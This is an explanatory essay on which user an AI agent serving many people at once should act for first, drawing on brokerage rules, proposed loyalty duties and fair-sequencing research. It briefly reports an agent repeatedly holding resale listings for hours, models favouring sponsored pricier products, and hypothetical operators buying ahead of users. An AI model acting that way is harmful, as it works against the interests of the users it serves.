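# Who an AI agent should serve first when it acts for several people at once

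## What the problem is and when acting first matters

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and also carries out tasks such as searching websites, filling in forms, making phone calls, and making bookings and payments. The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its *principal*, a term lawyers and economists have long used for the clients of human agents such as brokers and estate agents. Most of their theory begins with one agent and one principal, but a commercial AI agent seldom has only one, because the same product takes instructions from thousands or millions of people at once. Each of these people is a *user*, a principal who gives the agent requests to carry out. The company that runs the agent is the *operator*, and it may have its own interests in what the agent does. The operator is also a principal when it has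 the agent buy something on the company's account.

Economists call this arrangement common agency and have studied it mostly in government bodies and in firms with several shareholders. An agent with one principal may neglect the job or serve itself. When there are several principals, each also has a reason to pull the agent towards their own interest and away from the group's. With software, an operator may run a separate copy of the model for every user, so that no copy deals with two of them. The problem remains, because some part of the operator's system still determines whose action goes out first. It hardly matters to the people affected whether a model, a scheduler or server load sets the order.

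### Rival requests

The order in which an agent handles requests usually makes no difference. If one user asks for a summary of a report and another for a train timetable, the agent can do either first, and the second user loses at most a moment. Order matters for *rival requests*, where carrying out one first makes the result worse for another. An *ordering rule* states which of several rival requests the agent carries out first, and when.

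An agent can't tell from a single request whether it conflicts with others, because that depends on the supply and on what other people ask for. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*. They sent requests from four simulated users, in every possible order, to a resource with room for one, two, three or four of them, for a total of 96 cases. With four places, all the requests could succeed. In the other 72 cases, each request was valid by itself, but the four could not all succeed together. An older version of their software overbooked the resource all 72 times. A version that rejected all competing requests never overbooked, but it served nobody in those 72 cases. A version that handled requests one at a time filled the places exactly, and the order of the requests determined who got a place. These were scripted trials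 with no language model making choices, but the logic applies to any agent. Once demand exceeds supply, an agent without an ordering rule either serves people in some order anyway or leaves places empty.

As a running example, suppose a hotel has four rooms left. The first to sell costs 100 dollars, and the next three cost 120, 150 and 190 dollars in turn. Three users of one agent each ask for a room, Ana at 9:00:00, Ben at 9:00:01 and Chloe at 9:00:05. The operator also wants a room to resell. In a second case, a clinic has one appointment left and the same three users want it.

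An agent built to do as well as it can for everybody may still need a separate rule for whom to serve first. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts that aim into a formula. Each user *i* has a utility *Uᵢ*, a number for how well an action serves that user, and a priority weight *wᵢ* set by someone outside the model. The agent picks the action with the largest total *w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …*, within limits on what it may do and disclose. If Ana, Ben and Chloe have equal weights and utility is measured in dollars saved, all six orders in which the agent could serve them score the same, because the three users together pay 370 dollars in each. The clinic case also produces a tie if all three value the appointment equally. Someone has to break the tie by changing the weights or adding a rule.

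Ordinary training does not give a model an explicit rule for settling conflicts between users. Yang and colleagues, who built the Muses-Bench test suite for such cases, point out that training data normally puts every instruction under a single "user" role. When several people share an agent, developers usually write all their names into that one role. The researchers argue that without an explicit rule, a model may favour whoever words a request most assertively or appears most often in the conversation.

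### What going first is worth

At the clinic, the user who goes first gets the appointment and the other two get nothing, so a lead of one second helps as much as a lead of an hour. Restaurant tables can be scarce in the same way. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, described trying to book a table at a San Francisco restaurant at noon, the moment reservations opened on the booking site. A month of reservations was gone within about 90 seconds. Barmann suspected software, since many more people can now have an agent watch a site around the clock, but had no proof.

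An agent can also tie up a scarce item without buying it. Muse, a personal agent from Meta, did this in a test by Mia Sato, a reporter for The Verge, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026). Sato asked Muse to put ten listings from a resale site into a shopping cart, where the site holds items for 20 minutes. Muse put the listings back each time the hold ran out, which kept them from other shoppers for hours, though Sato did not intend to buy any of them. Another Muse user who wanted one of those items would have been shut out too.

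Going first at the hotel has a different benefit, because the user buys before the price rises. There are enough rooms for Ana, Ben, Chloe and the operator, but the order determines what each of them pays. Among the three users alone, going first instead of last saves 50 dollars. Shares work similarly, because a buyer takes the cheapest offers on the market and leaves more expensive ones for the next buyer. In these cases a late request still succeeds, and the user may never learn that going earlier would have been cheaper.

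A pending request can also reveal useful information. Anyone who sees three people ask for rooms in one hotel within five seconds can infer that the price is about to rise. *Front-running* means using knowledge of someone's pending order to act before it and profit. A front-runner acts because of what Ben has asked for, whereas Ana gains from starting early whether or not anyone knows about Ben. Hiding requests from those who might exploit them would remove the front-runner's gain without changing the other two.

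An agent is unusually well placed to see such things because it may hold private information from every user, while each user knows only their own. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that an agent can compare prices with what it has learned about a user's willingness to pay. Suppose the operator learns that Chloe would pay up to $185 for a hotel room. It buys the first room for $100. Ana and Ben then pay $120 and $150, the hotel's last room costs $190, and the operator offers Chloe the room it bought for $185. If the operator hadn't bought a room, Chloe would have paid $150.

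Users can also front-run each other, or at least their agent can do it for them. If Ben learns that the clinic has just had a cancellation and asks the agent to take the slot, the agent could use the news to book it for Ana instead. Ana would gain from Ben's effort, possibly without knowing he existed.

### User against user, operator against user

In these cases, users compete either with each other or with the operator. When Ana and Ben compete, one user's gain is the other's loss, and the users as a group still pay 370 dollars. When the operator competes with the users, the group loses money. The table shows the price each party pays if the agent serves the three users in the order they asked, with the operator served either last or first.

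| | Operator buys last | Operator buys first |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 120 |
| Ben | 120 | 150 |
| Chloe | 150 | 190 |
| Operator | 190 | 100 |

The operator saves 90 dollars by going first, and the three users together pay 90 dollars more. In the clinic case, the conflict is only between users, because the operator has no use for the appointment.

Some companies already run AI agents whose choices could benefit them. Booking.com, which makes its money selling travel, now has an agent named Lola that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). This is not evidence that Lola favours the company. Stanford HAI warns more generally that developers and the companies that deploy agents may steer them towards their own interests. When its brief came out in August 2026, no rule required them to disclose such conflicts. The institute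 wants the law to impose a duty of loyalty to the user. Brokers already face a related restriction on *trading ahead*, which means trading for themselves while holding a customer order that the same trade could have filled.

A duty of loyalty applies directly to the operator's wish for a room. It helps much less with the conflict between Ana and Ben, because the agent owes them the same loyalty. The two conflicts can also overlap, since an operator that sells a faster, more expensive subscription has a stake in which user goes first even if it never buys a room itself.

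### Agents that already book, buy and trade

Each part of this setting exists. OpenAI's ChatGPT can find open restaurant tables, book them and join waitlists (Komando, 2026, *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you*). In November the company added payment through ChatGPT Wallet. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but only Pro subscribers in the United States could use the wallet at launch. For now, users review the items and the total before each purchase, then approve it with a check such as a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects them to delegate more over time. While the check remains, it can be unclear who came first, because Ana may ask before Ben and approve after him.

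Meta's Muse handles a wider range of tasks. Herrera (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI is exploding in popularity—and drawing heated backlash*, described an app that connects users to many services and acts on them by itself, which has annoyed Amazon and others. When Muse reached Britain in November, restaurants there had trouble with automated requests, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026). InternetUA's *У Британії ШІ-боти телефонують у ресторани та бронюють столики* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian story, describes how one restaurateur, Dave Strauss, found himself arguing on the phone with a realistic voice that admitted to being an AI booking system. It adds that the booking platform Resy has banned bots. The question of order arises when several Muse users want the same table, because one call has to go through first.

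Other businesses allow AI agents to shop with them. Walmart, for example, lets authorised agents into its shop through its own gateway (Wilson, 2026, *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?*).

Agents may not yet make many transactions. Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb said in November 2026 that agents had made only a handful with them in recent weeks, against millions by people, according to TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*. But rides and takeaway meals are a poor guide to scarce goods, because one customer's order seldom shuts out another's. How often one agent's users compete for an item depends on how many people want it and how many of them use that agent. If fifty people try for a restaurant table and each has a one in a hundred chance of using a particular agent, the chance that at least two of them use it is about 9 per cent.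 It rises to about 97 per cent if each person's chance is one in ten.

The closest case to an observed collision comes from trading. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe a system that their own laboratory ran for 21 days in February and March. Users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, called vaults, and copies of one language model traded for all of them in a market of twelve tokens. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within a single hour, with a peak of 441 purchases in one minute. They traded through automated pools, in which each purchase raises the price for the next buyer. Each vault's agent had a turn about once every five minutes, so a user whose turn came a minute later at the peak could have bought after some 400 others. These figures show that one operator's users crowded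 into the same trade, but not who went first, what rule set the order, or what the later buyers lost.

For rooms, tables and appointments, no public record yet shows two users of one agent asking for the same thing, which of them the agent served first and what the other lost as a result. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, worry that the agents of well-resourced users could monopolise appointment slots, but they raise this as a possibility to study and have not observed it. The lack of records is only weak evidence that such conflicts are rare, because they are hard to notice. A disappointed user sees only that the table is gone, and the restaurant sees only a booking. Often only the operator could compare the two requests.

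### The competing answers

One view is that the operator must never go ahead of its users, so the agent should book the operator's room last, at 190 dollars, or not at all. Another is that the agent should serve requests in order of arrival, which gives Ana the cheapest room and the appointment. Some would say that a five-second difference is too small to rank anyone by, and that the agent should treat the three requests as equal and pool them (at about 123 dollars a room), draw lots or take turns. Others would order the requests by need, efficiency, rank or payment. If the order followed need, Chloe might go first at the clinic if she were the most seriously ill. The most restrictive view is that one agent should not act for Ana, Ben and Chloe against each other unless they have consented.

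## The view that the operator must never go ahead of its users

On the loyalty view, anyone who acts for others must not put themselves ahead of those people. An estate agent who learns from a client that a house is going cheap should not buy it first, even at the full asking price, because the client shared the news in order to get the house. The operator of an AI agent is in a similar position. Ana, Ben and Chloe hand over their requests so that the agent will find them rooms, and the operator could use those requests to take the rooms first.

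At the hotel, buying first instead of last saves the operator 90 dollars and raises the three users' total from 370 dollars to 460. If it went second, after Ana, it would pay 120 dollars and they would pay 440. The four rooms cost 560 dollars in any order, so the users pay whatever the operator saves. Going first is no less efficient, since the hotel earns the same and the same four parties get rooms. The objection is that the operator agreed to act for the users and then used its position against them.

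An operator that only wants to resell is a worse case. When it resold the first room to Chloe, it made 85 dollars, and the three users together paid 85 dollars more than they would have without it. If it had to buy last, it would pay 190 dollars, which is more than Chloe would pay for the room. The rule therefore makes reselling unprofitable, while an operator that wants to use a room can still buy one at a higher price.

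### Trading ahead, step by step

Stockbrokers have worked under a version of this principle since 1994. The current version is *5320. Prohibition Against Trading Ahead of Customer Orders*, which binds the American brokerage firms that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees.

Suppose a customer asks a firm to buy 1,000 shares at no more than $20 each, and the firm accepts the order but doesn't fill it immediately. Paragraph (a) of the rule now applies, as it would if the order came from a customer of another broker. The firm may not buy the same share for its own account at a price that would satisfy the customer's order, which here means $20 or less. It may still sell the share, because selling doesn't compete with the customer's order to buy. It may also buy at $20.01, which is above the customer's limit.

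The firm can buy for itself at $20 or less on one condition. If it buys 600 shares at $19.98, it must immediately afterwards fill 600 shares of the customer's order at $19.98 or better. So the firm can trade first, but it can't get a better price than the customer on those shares.

If the operator buys the 100-dollar hotel room while only Ana's request is waiting, it must then get her a room for 100 dollars or less. The next room costs 120 dollars, so the operator can either give Ana its own room and buy the next one, or pay 20 dollars of her bill. Either way, its own room ends up costing 120 dollars, the same as if it had let her go first. At the clinic there is no second appointment to give her, so the operator would have no way around the ban.

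Rule 5320 excuses some firms whose customers have consented or whose trading desks can't see the order. Otherwise, a firm that trades ahead of a customer's order breaks the rule whatever its reason, even if it planned the purchase long before the customer called. The rule also lets a firm buy shares in its own name solely to fill an order it has already received, if it passes them on within 60 seconds at the same price, excluding fees. Operators of AI agents would need a similar exception if they book rooms in their own name for users.

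Timing is a weak point when the rule for brokers is applied to AI. The rule protects customers once the firm accepts an order, so an operator that buys a room at 8:59, before anyone has asked, is not trading ahead. That is reasonable for a broker who doesn't know what customers will want next, but an agent that remembers Ana's past bookings may be able to predict what she will want. If the operator buys at 8:59 because Ana takes a room at that hotel every December, it follows the rule's wording but defeats its purpose.

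### When the operator and its users buy together

An operator may also combine its own purchase with those of its users, in which case nobody goes first unless the supply runs short. Under Article 69 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, part of the European Union's rules for investment firms, a firm that combines its own order with a client's must put the client first if the market fills only part of the total. If the joint order is for 1,000 shares, 600 for the client and 400 for the firm, and only 700 are available, the client gets all 600 and the firm gets 100.

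The exception applies when the firm can show, on reasonable grounds, that it could not have carried out the client's order on such good terms, or at all, without combining it with its own. It may then divide the shares in proportion to what each party asked for, which gives the client 420 and the firm 280. The same situation would arise if a hotel offered a discount only on bookings of four rooms, since Ana, Ben and Chloe would need a fourth guest to qualify. If the operator's room earns them the discount, it seems fair for the operator to share in it. The exception still protects the users to some degree, because the operator must justify its share by showing how its participation helped them. That is easy to show with a published group rate, but it would be harder if the operator merely asserted that buying in bulk got everyone a better deal.

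### Using what a pending request reveals

A firm can also exploit an order without taking what the customer wanted. FINRA's *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions* deals with large orders, usually of 10,000 shares or more, which can move the price. A firm with important non-public information about an imminent block order may not trade in that share, or in related instruments such as options on it, until the information becomes public or out of date. Rule 5320 would not prevent the trades in related instruments, because it covers only the security that the customer ordered. An AI operator would do something equivalent if it learned that many users wanted rooms in one hotel and bought up rooms next door before they looked there.

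Besides the firm's own account, Rule 5270 covers accounts that the firm manages at its own discretion and the accounts of customers to whom it has passed the information. A firm can therefore break the rule by tipping off a favoured client, even if it earns nothing from the trade.

The same reasoning applies when Ben hears of a cancellation at the clinic and the agent uses that information to book the slot for Ana. One person gets an appointment either way, but Ben loses the slot because he asked for it through the agent, and would have done better to phone the clinic himself. If users came to expect this, they would keep useful information to themselves, and the agent would serve all of them less well. *Designing Loyalty*, the Stanford brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), draws a comparison with lawyers, who breach their duty of loyalty if they use one client's information to benefit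 another, whether or not the first client is harmed.

European law contains a general ban of this kind. Article 67 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565 forbids investment firms from misusing information about pending client orders. Unlike FINRA's rule on block orders, it sets no minimum order size, and its wording doesn't limit the ban to cases where the firm profits.

What counts as misuse can still be unclear. Suppose Ana had asked on Monday for any appointment that week, and the agent learns of the cancellation only from Ben's request on Tuesday. FINRA allows a firm that knows of a block order to carry on with an earlier customer's order if it can show that the trade is unrelated to what it learned. The agent could not show that, because it could not have served Ana without Ben's news. A strict ban on misuse would therefore give Ben the slot, even though Ana asked first. If the agent had found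 the cancellation through its own regular check of the clinic's website, it could fill Ana's request without relying on Ben's news.

### Who owes loyalty when the agent is software

Brokers and lawyers owe these duties as people or firms that the law can hold to account, which software is not. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt applies agency law to AI agents and finds it useful for identifying problems such as disloyalty. Kolt is less confident about the traditional remedies of giving agents the right incentives, monitoring them and enforcing the rules. These may work badly on systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions are hard to interpret.

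Genasci Smith and colleagues would put the duty on the companies that develop the model and those that offer the agent to users, because an AI agent has no assets to pay a judgment. They doubt that courts will extend existing agency law to these companies, because that law requires the principal to control the agent directly. They therefore want Congress to create the duty by statute, limited to the task the user has delegated and starting with sectors such as health care and finance.

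Under their proposal, companies would disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent. They would not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also get consent before certain high-stakes actions.

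The restriction on data covers most cases in which an operator competes with its users' requests. An operator that buys the first room because three users have just asked for one is using their requests for its own benefit. But an operator that had always meant to buy that room doesn't use anyone's data or steer anyone. Only the general duty to act in users' best interests could apply, and a judge would have to decide whether it did. Rule 5320 covers that operator without any argument over the general duty, which is a reason to write the ordering rule down separately.

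A bill in the US Senate, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, would cover ordinary shopping as well. Senator Warner (2026) released a draft in June. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. Under the draft, an agent may not manage a user's purchases in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". It also may not cause users reasonably foreseeable harm, act against their reasonable expectations, or use their data for any secondary commercial purpose.

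These duties support the loyalty view, but their wording leaves gaps. The draft defines a "custodial user agent" as software and refers separately to the company behind it as the provider, but it is the company that would gain from a cheap hotel room. A court might well read the ban as covering the provider too, and Davis Wright Tremaine summarise it as a duty to avoid self-dealing, but the text would be safer if it named the company. The definition of user data is also too narrow, because it covers only information that someone could reasonably link to a specific person. It may not cover a count of how many users want rooms tonight, which is all an operator needs to predict that the price will rise.

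The draft applies when agents deal with online platforms that have more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. A clinic's own small booking page would not qualify. The Federal Trade Commission would count each affected user as a separate violation, so penalties could add up. A single purchase ahead of Ana, Ben and Chloe could count as three violations.

### What developers tell their models

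OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should treat the companies and people who instruct them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's own instructions above those of developers, and developers' above users'. Developers are companies that build products on OpenAI's models, so they are often an agent's operators. OpenAI gives them broad latitude, reasoning that companies that restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors.

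The Model Spec's section "No other objectives" tells the model not to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and a good answer explains that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this section as a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits, not the ranking of instructions or the treatment of revenue.

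So a model in ChatGPT that decided by itself to buy the first room for OpenAI would violate the company's instructions. But the section doesn't mention revenue for developers, such as a travel company that uses the same model. A developer's instruction to buy its own room first would outrank Ana's request. Higher-ranking rules could still block that instruction, but the rule against violating laws would do so only if a law forbids the purchase.

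*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Anthropic's model, Claude, to lean towards the operator when the operator's goals conflict with a user's, unless this would mean actively harming users, deceiving them, or withholding information in ways that damage their interests. An operator may limit what Claude does for users, but may not use it to work against their basic interests.

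Some cases are easy under this test. An operator that tells Claude not to book hotels at all is limiting its help, while one that has Claude use Chloe's private spending limit to charge her 185 dollars is working against her. Buying the room first falls between these cases. It costs Ana 20 dollars, Ben 30 and Chloe 40, but the operator could argue that it only bought a room on the open market, as anyone might. Careful readers could disagree about whether such sums affect a user's basic interests.

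That uncertainty arises because Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules. But Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules make sense when a lack of firm commitments would give people a reason to manipulate the model. An operator that can save 90 dollars each time it persuades a model to let it go first has such a reason.

Better instructions to the model would not always stop the operator from going ahead of its users. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec describes the model, not the entire product. If a scheduler outside the model sends the operator's purchase first, the users still pay 460 dollars, even if the model follows its instructions perfectly. FINRA's rules avoid this problem because they bind the firm, whichever part places the trade.

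Some evidence suggests that models favour a company when its commercial interests are involved. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton in which models, in most cases, recommended a sponsored product over an identical but cheaper one, even when the sponsored product cost twice as much. The study tested recommendations, not the order of purchases, so it doesn't show that a model would buy its operator's room first. But the results make it risky to assume that a model will protect users without a rule requiring it to.

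### Who pays for the service

One objection to the loyalty view is that somebody has to pay for the agent. An operator could offer it free and state in the terms that it may sometimes buy ahead of its users. Ana might accept those terms in exchange for software that finds her a room in seconds, and if she doesn't, she can use another agent. A ban would stop her from choosing the free agent even if she were happy with its terms.

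But the operator can raise the same money openly. Suppose it buys last, for 190 dollars, and charges each user a 30-dollar fee. The fees bring in 90 dollars, so its room costs it 100 dollars net, just as if it had gone first. Ana now pays 130 dollars, Ben 150 and Chloe 180, again 460 in total. The users are no better off as a group, but each can see the charge before choosing an agent. Warner takes this approach in the draft bill, which lets providers charge fees but doesn't let users waive the agent's duties by contract, terms of service or any other form of consent. Davis Wright Tremaine expects such duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees.

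The appeal to competition is weak here because users can't see when the operator goes ahead of them. Ben doesn't know that the operator took a cheaper room just before he paid 150 dollars for his, so he has no reason to switch to a competitor. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly argue that disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and who have an alternative.

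The reply is stronger for a user who understands the bargain. A 30-dollar fee applies to every booking, whereas the operator's priority hurts Ana only on the rare day when both want the same hotel, so she could reasonably prefer the priority. FINRA lets institutions and customers with large orders accept a similar arrangement, but Warner's draft would not let anyone do so. The case for a ban is therefore strongest where the priority is hidden, and weakens as users learn what they are giving up.

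Companies may also object that loyalty is too hard to specify for a complex model. Owens and Law think that if a company can't make its agent act in good faith, that is a reason not to deploy it. The objection carries less weight for rival requests, because "the operator buys last" is about as precise as an instruction can be.

### The order among the users

If the operator goes last, the agent can serve Ana, Ben and Chloe in any of the six possible orders without breaking the rule, though Chloe pays 100 dollars in some and 150 in others. The rule also doesn't determine who gets the slot at the clinic. The ban on misusing requests excludes a few choices, such as giving Ana a slot that the agent knows about only through Ben, but it doesn't settle who should get a slot that all three found themselves.

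The brokers' rule has the same gap. Paragraph (a) of Rule 5320 deals with a firm and "the customer order". If a firm holds orders from three customers and buys one lot of shares for itself, the paragraph doesn't settle whose order the firm must fill. FINRA requires firms to have a written method for ranking pending orders, but the rule doesn't specify the ranking.

A duty of loyalty to users produces odd results when it is applied to users' claims against each other. Warner's draft forbids an agent to cause a user reasonably foreseeable harm. At the hotel, whoever goes second will foreseeably pay more than whoever goes first, so on a literal reading no order would be lawful. OpenAI's ranking doesn't settle which user goes first either, since they all have the same authority. OpenAI tell the model to follow the later of two instructions with equal authority, which is sensible when one person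 changes their mind. But if Ana, Ben and Chloe shared a conversation and the model applied this rule mechanically, Chloe would get the appointment because she asked last.

Article 67 of the European regulation covers priority among clients in a separate clause rather than deriving it from loyalty. The clause generally requires firms to carry out comparable client orders one after another.

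## The view that requests should be served in order of arrival

Time priority means serving comparable requests in the order they arrived. Under this rule, Ana pays 100 dollars at the hotel, Ben 120 and Chloe 150, and Ana gets the appointment at the clinic. *Optimal Queue Design* (2023) describes first come, first served as the oldest and by far the most common way to run a queue.

Serving requests in order of arrival requires very little information. The agent only needs to know when each of the three users' requests arrived, not who the users are, what they pay for the service or how forcefully they write. To rank them by need, it would have to find out how ill each of them is and whether they are telling the truth.

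Serving requests in order of arrival also lets the agent act immediately. When Ana asks at 9:00:00, nobody is ahead of her, so the agent can book the 100-dollar room without waiting to see who else asks. Under a rule based on need, it would have to wait, because a needier user might ask a minute later. Ana can also rely on her place, since no later request moves her back.

Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Equal Opportunity*, formalize part of this case with two principles from economics. Impartiality requires that requests alike in every relevant respect have the same chance of going first. Consistency requires that whether Ana goes before Ben doesn't depend on whether Chloe also asks. A rule meets both principles if it scores each request on its own relevant features and breaks ties at random. Time priority meets them by using arrival time as the score. But a rule that scored need or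 payment could also meet them, so the principles support fixed scoring in general rather than arrival time in particular.

Arrival order is also hard to manipulate. An operator that wanted to favour Chloe would have to falsify a record or pretend that Ana's request was of a different kind. If the rule weighed several factors, the operator could favour her by giving one of them slightly more weight. Users can't gain by repeating a request either. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is Money*, point out that random ordering on a blockchain encourages people to send many copies of a transaction, whereas under time priority only the first copy counts.

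The economist Yeon-Koo Che gives a different argument in *Optimal Queue Design*. Che looks for the best way to ration something scarce when people join a queue, and stay in it, only if that is worth their while. Under a mild condition, the best design serves them in order of arrival. One attraction is that people move closer to the front as they wait, which gives them a reason to stay. This argument fits a clinic's waiting list better than requests that arrive five seconds apart. Ana gives up almost nothing by leaving a request open with an agent, so the operator hardly needs to reward her for waiting. Serving the earliest request first also favors people with fast software.

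### Which requests are comparable

European securities law applies time priority to firms that act for several clients. Article 28 of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, requires firms to have procedures that treat each client's orders promptly and fairly relative to other clients' orders and the firm's own trading interests. The procedures must allow firms to carry out "otherwise comparable" client orders in the order they received them. This time rule covers only client orders, so a firm can't use it to justify buying for itself first because it had the idea before its client did.

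The more detailed clause in Article 67 lets a firm depart from the sequence if the nature of the order or market conditions make following it impracticable, or if the client's interests require otherwise. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has the same rule and exceptions in its handbook. The FCA's *COBS 11.3 Client order handling* also requires firms to record client orders promptly and accurately, without which nobody could reconstruct the sequence.

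The exception for the client's interests should be read narrowly. Going first is always in Chloe's interest, so if that were enough to justify an exception, the rule would never bind anyone. The exception makes more sense when a firm delays an order to benefit the client who placed it, for instance by buying a large block of shares in stages. Article 28 supports this reading, because it lets the European Commission define when firms may depart from prompt execution to get clients better terms.

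Article 28 doesn't define "comparable". The one example in the FCA's guidance is that orders are not comparable if they arrive by different media and the firm could not practicably handle them in sequence. An operator of AI agents could seldom rely on this exception, since typed and spoken requests both become timestamped digital records.

Differences in what people ask for are harder to handle. Suppose Ben will pay no more than 110 dollars for a room. If Ana goes first, the next room costs 120 dollars and Ben gets nothing. If Ben goes first, he pays 100 dollars and Ana pays 120, so both get a room. Article 28 doesn't settle whether Ben's limit makes his request different in kind. At the clinic, somebody could argue that an urgent case is not comparable with a routine check-up, which would bring need back into the ranking. An operator could just as easily declare that premium subscribers'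 requests are a separate class. Serving comparable requests in order of arrival is impartial only if the definition of "comparable" doesn't depend on who is asking, so the operator should fix that definition before any requests arrive.

### When a request arrives

Under Article 28, an order's place in the queue depends on when the firm receives it. That works for complete orders, but people often give an AI agent a request in pieces. Suppose Ana asks for a room at 9:00:00 without saying which night, and answers the agent's question about the date at 9:00:20. Ben sends a complete request at 9:00:01 but doesn't approve the payment until 9:00:30. Chloe sends a complete request at 9:00:05, having approved the payment in advance. Ana is first if arrival means the first message, Ben if it means a complete request, and Chloe if it means a complete request with payment approved. All three definitions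 are reasonable, and each produces a different set of prices.

| The request arrives when | Ana pays | Ben pays | Chloe pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| the user asks | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| the request is complete | 150 | 100 | 120 |
| the agent can first act on it | 120 | 150 | 100 |

The first definition is the easiest to record, but it encourages vague requests. Ana could ask for "a room some time in December" to hold a place in every queue and fill in the details later. The second removes that advantage, but it lets the agent move Ana down the queue by asking her an unnecessary question. The third avoids holding up Chloe while Ben looks for his phone, but it favours people who let the agent spend without asking, and it lets the operator's timetable affect the order. In the cryptocurrency trading system in which each user's agent had a turn about every five minutes, that timetable could have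 mattered far more than when the user gave an instruction.

A compromise would treat Ana's request as arriving with her first message if she named the hotel and answered any questions within, say, a minute. The operator has to choose a definition before it knows who would gain from it.

Time priority can also conflict with the ban on misusing a user's request. For example, Ana might ask first, but the agent learns of the clinic's cancellation only from Ben. The operator can combine the two rules by having the agent exclude any request it could fill only with another user's information, then serve the rest in order of arrival.

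Even a complete request takes time to travel. Ana may press the button before Ben but have a slower connection, so his request reaches the operator first. Zhang and colleagues call the moment of pressing the button the invocation time, and treat location and connection speed as irrelevant features that shouldn't affect the order. In their example, two traders, one in Europe and one in Australia, try to claim a $200,000 profit at the same instant. If the European comes first 75 per cent of the time because more of the servers are in Europe, the European's expected profit is $150,000 and the Australian's is $50,000.

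Ordering requests by the time on each user's own device would remove the effect of distance, but users could set their clocks back. Secure hardware that certifies the time would not fully solve this. Kelkar, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Order-Fairness for Byzantine Consensus* (2020) that a user could obtain a certified time, hold the request back, and send it only if it turned out to be worthwhile.

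Zhang and colleagues instead accept some error but limit it in two ways. If *n* people ask at the same instant, the probability of each possible order must lie within ε of 1/*n*!, its value if all orders were equally likely. And if one person asks at least a time Δ before another, the earlier request must come first. With honest servers and perfect measurement, both ε and Δ can be zero. In practice, the researchers add random noise to the recorded times to mask differences in connection speed, which lowers ε but raises Δ. They kept ε below 5 per cent with noise of up to five times the longest network delay. If that delay is 400 milliseconds, the noise can reach two seconds. The system might then reverse the order of Ana and Ben, who asked one second apart, but Chloe would still come third.

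### Several servers, several orders

An operator with more than one server may have several records of which request arrived first. Designers of blockchains have studied this problem closely. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, whose owners need not trust each other. For decades, researchers on such systems required only that the computers agree on a single order and that every valid transaction eventually be included. Whoever proposed the next set of transactions could usually order it as they liked, and could profit by putting their own purchase ahead of someone else's.

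The phrase "fair sequencing" goes back to a September 2020 proposal from Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains. In *Fair Sequencing Services*, Juels, Breidenbach and Tramèr (2020) suggested that a network of servers should receive transactions and agree on their order, so that no single party could dictate it. They thought arrival time was a natural basis for the order, but asked what "first come, first served" means when the servers disagree about which transaction arrived first. They pointed to an answer in Aequitas, a protocol that Juels had published with Kelkar and colleagues a month earlier.

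Kelkar and colleagues define *order fairness* through the order in which servers receive requests. If at least a fraction γ (gamma) of the servers receive one request before another, the final order must also put it first. γ is more than a half and at most 1. With three servers and γ at two thirds, any two servers that receive a pair of requests in the same order settle the order of that pair.

This sounds undemanding, but it can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose three servers receive the requests from Ana, Ben and Chloe in these orders:

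| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| Server 2 | Ben | Chloe | Ana |
| Server 3 | Chloe | Ana | Ben |

Servers 1 and 3 list Ana before Ben, servers 1 and 2 list Ben before Chloe, and servers 2 and 3 list Chloe before Ana. No single order can match the majority of servers on all three pairs. If the agent serves Ana, then Ben, then Chloe, it contradicts the two servers that list Chloe before Ana. Starting with Ben or Chloe contradicts the majority on another pair. This is the Condorcet paradox, known from elections in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

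Cycles can still occur with a higher threshold. With a hundred servers and a hundred requests, the same rotation produces a cycle in which 99 servers agree on every step. Requiring all the servers to agree would break the cycle, but then a single dishonest server could block any ranking by misreporting one pair. A protocol that allows for such a server must treat 99 matching reports as possibly unanimous, so the cycle returns. *Wendy, the Good Little Fairness Widget* (2020), a separate proposal by Klaus Kursawe, also concludes that full fairness is impossible and uses weaker definitions.

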